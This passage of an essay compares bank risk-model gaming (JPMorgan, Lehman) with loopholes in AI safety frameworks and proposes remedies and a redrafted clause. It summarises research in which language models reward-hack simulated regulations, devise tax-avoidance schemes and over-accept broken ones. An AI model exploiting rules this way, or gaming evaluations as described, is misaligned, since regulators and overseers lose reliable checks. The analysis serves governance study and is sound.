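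The new model cut the portfolio's measured risk by about half and ended the breach, but the bank didn't lower the investment office's limit to match. If a model halves every risk estimate, a $95 million limit allows positions whose risk the old model would have estimated at $190 million. The portfolio roughly tripled over the quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the face value of its contracts. It lost at least $6.2 billion that year. On 10 May, JPMorgan revoked the new model after finding calculation errors and a reliance on manual data entry.

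Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders, designed the model at a trading manager's request. He had never designed a VaR model before, and he told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he had felt rushed.

Hagan had a serious argument for changing the old model. Losses should have exceeded its estimate on 12 or 13 days a year, but he said this hadn't happened once in the previous year. If the model had been accurate and each day independent, the chance of no such days in 250 would have been about three in a million (0.95^250). The old model probably overstated the risk in ordinary markets. This justified reviewing it, but not rushing in a replacement during a breach while keeping the same limit.

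AI companies can also have good technical reasons for changing the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic, for example, gave a plausible reason for making the warning mark in its virus trial harder to reach. JPMorgan normally ran a new risk model alongside the old one for several months to compare results. An AI company could likewise publish results under both the old and new versions of a test for its next few models, and apply the stricter result until an outsider had reviewed the change.

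### How well the remedies have worked

US banks already needed written approval from their regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), for models that determined how much capital they held, but not for models they used only to manage risk internally. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that JPMorgan had failed to obtain the approval it needed for the new VaR model.

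The OCC also missed several chances to intervene. JPMorgan's routine reports disclosed the breaches, and its notices in January showed that a new risk model would sharply lower the investment office's measured risk. The OCC asked no questions until newspapers exposed the trades in April. Giving regulators or embedded evaluators more data about AI models will not help much if nobody has to respond to it. The Subcommittee recommended investigating any change to a risk model that substantially lowers measured risk, and an AI regulator could apply the same rule to changes in capability tests.

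Regulators have since become warier of banks' own models. In March 2026, US agencies proposed to stop banks from using these models to calculate capital requirements for credit and operational risk, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. Banks could still use them for market risk, the risk of losses from changing prices, but only with approval for each trading desk, as Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains.

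Backtesting compares a model's predictions with what later happened. Hagan's argument about the old VaR model was an informal backtest, and it supported a looser model. Results from a calm year can show that a model is too cautious about ordinary days, but not how it will perform in a crisis. Backtesting therefore works better alongside a limit on how much the bank can benefit from its own model.

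Basel III sets such a limit, called an output floor. A bank must calculate its capital on at least 72.5 percent of the risk-weighted assets given by the regulators' standard method, even if its own models produce a lower figure. In January 2012, for example, JPMorgan's standard model put the risk-weighted assets of its investment office's portfolio at $40.3 billion, while the office's own method gave $20.9 billion. If a 72.5 percent floor had applied to this portfolio, with the bank's model as the standard, the office's figure could not have gone below $29.2 billion, and the reduction would have been $11.1 billion instead of $19.4 billion.

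However, Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the US proposal does not apply the floor to market risk. JPMorgan's office was taking market risk, so under that proposal the main protection against a similar change would be the need for the supervisor's approval.

A safety framework could have a floor too. If a model passed a fixed set of public tests, the company would have to apply minimum safeguards, even if its own experts concluded the model was below the threshold. The company could still argue that the model didn't need the full safeguards, but it would gain less by doing so.

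Under an anti-avoidance rule, supervisors consider why a bank arranged a transaction as it did, so they don't have to list every possible arrangement. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision included such a rule in 1988, when it opposed letting banks buy each other's shares in arrangements "designed artificially to inflate" their capital. The Committee wrote no similar rule for credit lines that banks keep renewing.

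A rule of this kind might also have covered a plan that Hagan proposed in March 2012. He wanted to divide the portfolio's positions between two risk models in whatever way produced the lowest capital charge, and he called the split "a matter of labeling". In a safety framework, an anti-avoidance rule could keep a duty in force when a company divides a training project, renames a release or times a change mainly to escape that duty.

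Purpose is hard to prove. Valukas could read Lehman's internal emails only because the firm had gone bankrupt. An outsider can sometimes infer the purpose from the cost, as with Repo 105. If an AI company paid more to train two models just under a compute threshold than to train one better model above it, it would have to explain why.

The last remedy is to hold the people who sign personally liable. Valukas found claims strong enough to put before a court against Lehman's former chief executive, three former finance chiefs and Ernst & Young. But his report appeared about eighteen months after the collapse, too late to protect Lehman's investors. Personal liability protects investors in time only if the threat of it makes people hesitate before signing.

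Lehman's global financial controller, Martin Kelly, warned two successive finance chiefs that Repo 105 could damage the firm's reputation. A written record of similar warnings at an AI company would make it harder for an executive who approved a release to claim ignorance. California's SB 53 is weaker on personal accountability because it penalizes the developer rather than the executive who approved the decision.

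### Why banks' risks are easier to check

Bank supervisors can do more than publish criticism. In January 2013, for example, the OCC issued a cease-and-desist order against JPMorgan. The bank also had to send the OCC regular figures measured in money, a common unit. AI companies have no comparable unit for the danger a model poses.

Banks also generate much more evidence about whether their models are right. Suppose a bank claims that its losses will exceed a VaR estimate on 5 percent of trading days, but they actually exceed it on 10 percent. In a year of 250 trading days, the bank should see about 25 such days instead of 12 or 13, which is enough to cast serious doubt on the model.

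Suppose an AI company claims that its model has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, but the real figure is 1 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 percent at the claimed rate and is still 90 percent at the real one (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). A regulator would therefore learn very little from ten safe years about which figure was correct.

JPMorgan had a similar problem with another measure, which estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. At a 99 percent confidence level, losses should exceed such an estimate about once in a century, so nobody could backtest it in a reasonable time. In early March 2012, the measure showed a possible loss of $6.3 billion. Peter Weiland, the investment office's chief market risk officer, wrote that such a loss was "very difficult for us to imagine" and that the numbers looked "like garbage".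 The actual loss was at least $6.2 billion. The close match may be partly luck, but the bank dismissed the warning while it could still have avoided the worst trades, which came later that month.

An AI company can at least backtest its safeguards. If it claims that its filters stop 99 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon, a red team making 1,000 attempts should succeed about ten times. Thirty successes would be strong evidence that the claim was wrong. The company could repeat the test every month and publish its predictions beforehand. The tests would not show how many real attackers there are or what they could do with the help they got, so the company would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe largely by judgment.

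Banks and AI companies also differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake. JPMorgan's shareholders bore most of the losses from its bad model, and the bank had enough capital to survive. An AI company's shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and the company has no equivalent of capital to absorb the harm to everyone else.

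## Judging how serious a loophole is and repairing it

A hostile reading of a single framework can easily turn up fifty gaps. No company will fix them all, and a regulator who receives the list can't tell which matter most. The reviewer therefore has to rank the gaps and propose better wording for the worst.

### Four questions for each finding

The reader first asks whether the company could use the gap without violating anything in the document. If another passage forbids the conduct, the finding is at most untidy drafting. The reader then asks whether employees, customers and courts would notice, since they can react only to what they can see. Next, the reader estimates how much more risk the policy allows with the gap than without it. Finally, the reader checks whether the company has already used the gap.

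Suppose a policy contains these three invented clauses:

- "The chief executive may suspend any safeguard at any time, without giving a reason."
- "Days spent waiting for information do not count towards any deadline in this policy."
- "We will tell the government about serious incidents as soon as practicable."

| | Suspending safeguards | Days spent waiting | Reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
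| Usable without a breach? | Yes, but a later section bars everyone from running a model while its safeguards are suspended | Yes | Yes |
| Visible to outsiders? | Yes, because the product goes offline | No, because nobody publishes the count | Yes, once the incident becomes public |
| Added risk | Almost none | Large | Moderate |
| Used so far? | Once, in a drill | Unknown | Yes, when a report took nine weeks |

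The sentence about waiting is the dangerous one, because it can delay safeguards for months without anyone planning it. The sentence about the chief executive would make a better headline, but it is an emergency brake. Suppose the policy gives the company 30 days to add safeguards after a model already in use crosses a threshold. The safety team asks another department for usage data on the first day, and the department takes five months to reply. Because the clock stops while the team waits, the company is still on day one, and the model has been running without the safeguards for five months.

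Adding up scores would hide the difference between the two clauses. If each question is worth up to three points, the waiting clause might get 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 and the reporting clause 3 + 1 + 2 + 3, so both would total nine. It is better to drop the gaps that the company can't use, rank the rest by added risk, and use the other two answers to decide which repairs are urgent. "Unknown" should not count as "no", because the lack of known cases is little reassurance if outsiders couldn't see a gap being used.

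### How hostile readers go wrong

The most common mistake is to quote a sentence without reading the passage that limits it, as with the clause about the chief executive. Another is to treat every judgment call as evasion. Stelling and colleagues score "may consider" lower than "will", but they accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. It is fairer to check whether the company ever makes judgments against its own commercial interest, as Anthropic did when it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution.

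Hostile readers can also penalise the companies that publish most. Stelling and colleagues excluded system cards and research papers from their scores partly because companies publish such different amounts, and they warn that their method may underrate a company with good practices but a sparse document. One remedy is to record omissions as findings. For example, a reader who criticises one company's incident deadline should also note if a competitor has none.

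The worst outcome of criticizing frameworks would be teaching companies to write them less precisely. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds that the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Whatever xAI's reason, if critics object only when companies fail to meet their stated numbers, every company has a reason to delete them. Critics should therefore treat removing a number as seriously as failing to meet it.

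Criticism can also make a text more precise. Anthropic clarified two passages of its policy in April 2026, including its definition of a doubling in AI progress, after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear.

### The case for loose wording

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore usually take more work to write. Standards take more work to obey or apply, because everyone who does so must work out what they mean.

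Suppose a precise test for dangerous hacking ability takes 400 hours to write and 2 hours to apply, while the phrase "significant help" takes 40 hours to agree on and 20 hours to argue over each time it is applied. Both options take the same total time after 20 decisions (400 + 2 × 20 = 40 + 20 × 20). A company that assesses five models a year would need four years to reach that point, and the test would probably be out of date by then. Twelve such companies sharing one test would reach it in four months. Loose wording therefore makes more sense for a single company than for an industry body or a regulator.

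Anthropic found the wording of its own safety policy too rigid. When it disclosed in October 2024 that it had fallen short of the policy, it argued that a three-day delay had led to better tests and that the tests it substituted were stronger than those the policy named. It concluded that it needed "more flexibility" in its policies and better tracking of compliance.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, an early review of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, recommended that companies quantify their thresholds as far as possible. But it warned that with too many numbers, developers might "check the boxes" instead of using their judgment, and that the boxes could soon be obsolete.

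The main reply is that no court interprets a safety framework. A legal standard works because somebody independent eventually decides what "reasonable" meant. Under a framework, the company decides, usually after it has built the model and knows what a delay would cost. Outsiders know less about that cost, so the company can exaggerate it when arguing that a safeguard would be unreasonable.

Anthropic's examples also needed only smaller repairs, such as a short grace period and permission to replace a test with a harder one, rather than a general loosening. Flexibility about methods can extend to the promise itself, as it did when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments an error and prefers aspirational goals.

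Numerical thresholds can also leave loopholes. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) asked whether a catastrophe should start at 10,000 deaths, 100,000, or more. She warned that without a rigorous justification for the figure, a company could argue for a higher one to put its system in a lower risk class.

The best compromise is probably to use rules for procedure and a standard for danger. A company can easily specify in advance what its deadlines are, who makes decisions and what records it keeps. What makes a model dangerous changes faster, so a standard suits it better, provided the framework specifies who applies the standard and what happens when they are unsure.

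### Checks on the reader

For any safety measurement, Kasirzadeh asks whether different evaluators would reach the same result. A hostile reading of a framework should meet that test too. Two people can read the framework separately and record their findings before comparing them. If only one finds a gap, the other may have missed it, or the first may have misread the text. In Stelling and colleagues' study, one researcher scored each criterion and two others then reviewed the scores. This takes less work, but a reviewer who has already seen a score may be slower to question it. They partly made up for this by publishing the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

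A third person should then argue the company's side and try to defeat as many findings as possible. This person would have found the section that makes the chief executive's power a restraint. The role works only if this person gets as much credit for removing a false finding as the first two readers get for a real one.

The readers should also write down how they expect the company to use each gap, by when, and with what probability. For example, a reader might put a 30 percent chance on the company missing a safeguard deadline by June and citing days spent waiting. If a reader makes ten independent predictions at 30 percent and those probabilities are accurate, about three should come true, and the chance that none does is under 3 percent (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028). A reader whose ten predictions all fail is therefore probably too suspicious, at least about the gaps whose use outsiders would notice.

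### Language models as extra readers

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, found that models can discover loopholes without being asked to look for them. They trained a small open model by rewarding it for strategies that scored well under simulated rules. They based 32 of their 72 simulations on real regulations, from which they removed the amendments that later closed known loopholes. The model's strategies matched 61 percent of those amendments. In a simulation of airline fares, a single plan matched nine out of ten. Under this plan, travellers would book a cheaper ticket with a stop at their real destination, bring only hand luggage and skip the last flight.

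These results probably overstate the model's ability. The loopholes were already public, so it may have read about some of them during its original training. Even without the extra training, it matched 54 percent when the researchers sampled many answers. It also judged its own work poorly. When asked to criticise the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that a human expert must still check any loophole a model proposes.

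Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) set a harder test in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* They gave two models the legal texts, background facts and goals behind 36 real tax schemes and asked them to devise a strategy for each. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 strategies that fully worked, one of them apparently new, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced 7.

The researchers then spoiled each of the 36 real schemes by changing one step and asked newer models whether the result was still potentially viable. An expert would have rejected all 36. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But a model that agrees too readily will confirm loopholes that don't exist.

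Models also produce far more findings than anyone can use. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a study of Greek legislation, used Llama 3.3 to list every ambiguity in 20 laws. The model returned 312, almost 16 per law, most commonly vague wording such as "reasonable timeframe". The same request applied to a safety framework would probably produce a similar list, most of it harmless.

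The choice of model also matters. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five models rate the similarity of AI safety policy documents from 0 to 5. The ratings varied substantially between models and differed by an average of one to two points from those of three human experts, who largely agreed with one another. The researchers recommend combining several models. For a safety framework, these should come from different companies, so that no company's framework is assessed only by its own model.

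Someone must also check every quotation, because a language model may invent one. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented legal citations did not consistently become rarer. A framework is a single document, so searching it for the exact words takes seconds.

Another method is to translate a law into formal rules and have a computer search them for profitable loopholes. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) exposed a tax loophole this way, but found that language models were not yet good enough at the translation. A safety framework would be even harder to translate, because someone would first have to decide what "sufficiently" means, and the loophole often lies in that decision.

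### Repairing one clause

Another invented clause reads, "If testing indicates that a model could significantly assist attacks on critical infrastructure, we will promptly put appropriate safeguards in place." The company could skip the tests or decide that the help isn't significant. It could also release the model while it worked "promptly" on safeguards that it alone considered appropriate. The table builds a replacement one or two sentences at a time.

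| Addition | New wording | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "A model is attack-capable if it takes control of at least 4 of our 40 simulated power, water and hospital networks, or if the panel finds that it would otherwise make serious attacks on such systems much more likely." | The company must build the networks and keep them up to date |
| Default | "We treat a model as attack-capable if we have not tested it or the results are unclear." | Some harmless models wait for safeguards they don't need |
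| Decider | "A panel of three decides. No member works on the launch or earns a bonus from it, and one comes from outside the company." | Decisions take longer, and the panel knows the model less well |
| Deadline | "We will not release an attack-capable model until an outside team has failed in at least 990 of 1,000 attempts to defeat its safeguards. If the model is already in use, we will meet this standard within 14 days or withdraw it." | Teams may rush, and customers may lose a product they rely on |
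| Public record | "Within seven days of each decision, we will publish the scores, the reasons and any dissent, leaving out only details that would help an attacker." | Competitors and opposing lawyers will read it, so the panel may write more guardedly |
| Exception | "The panel may let organisations that are under attack use the model without these safeguards, once, for up to 30 days. We will announce this, charge nothing, and release no other model until it ends." | Someone could misuse the model during those 30 days, and unrelated products may be late |

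The definition combines a rule, the score, with a standard, the panel's judgment. The score sets a minimum, like the output floor in bank regulation. The panel can't rate a model below it, but can still catch a danger that the simulations miss.

Of the additions, the default burdens the company most, because it delays any model whose test results are unclear. If ten models are in doubt and only one is dangerous, nine harmless models are delayed too. That is reasonable if it prevents an attack on a power grid. The default also gives the company a reason to pay for clearer tests, whereas under the original clause it benefited from unclear ones.

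The company would have to give something up to use the exception, outsiders would see it being used, and it would expire. Without the exception, a company facing a real emergency might amend the whole clause.

The new clause also has to fit the rest of the policy. If the policy still contains the sentence about days spent waiting, the 14-day deadline could stretch to months. The company would have to delete that sentence or exempt this deadline from it.

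A serious gap remains because the company's own staff run the simulations. A hurried team with poor tools might report that the model took control of only 2 of 40 networks. That result would understate what the model can do, but it would look clear, so the default for uncertain results wouldn't apply. The panel would see only what the testers sent it. The company would release the model with no safeguards against these attacks. This wouldn't violate the framework's wording, and outsiders probably wouldn't notice.

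Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they closed loopholes in their simulations. Many of the patches changed the wording but not the underlying mechanism, so the model found strategies that complied with the new wording and still exploited the same mechanism. In this clause, the mechanism is the company's control over the evidence. Having an outside team repeat the simulations would weaken that control, but it would take more time and give outsiders deeper access to an unreleased model. Even then, the company could amend the clause the day before a launch, unless a law or another part of the policy required it to give notice.
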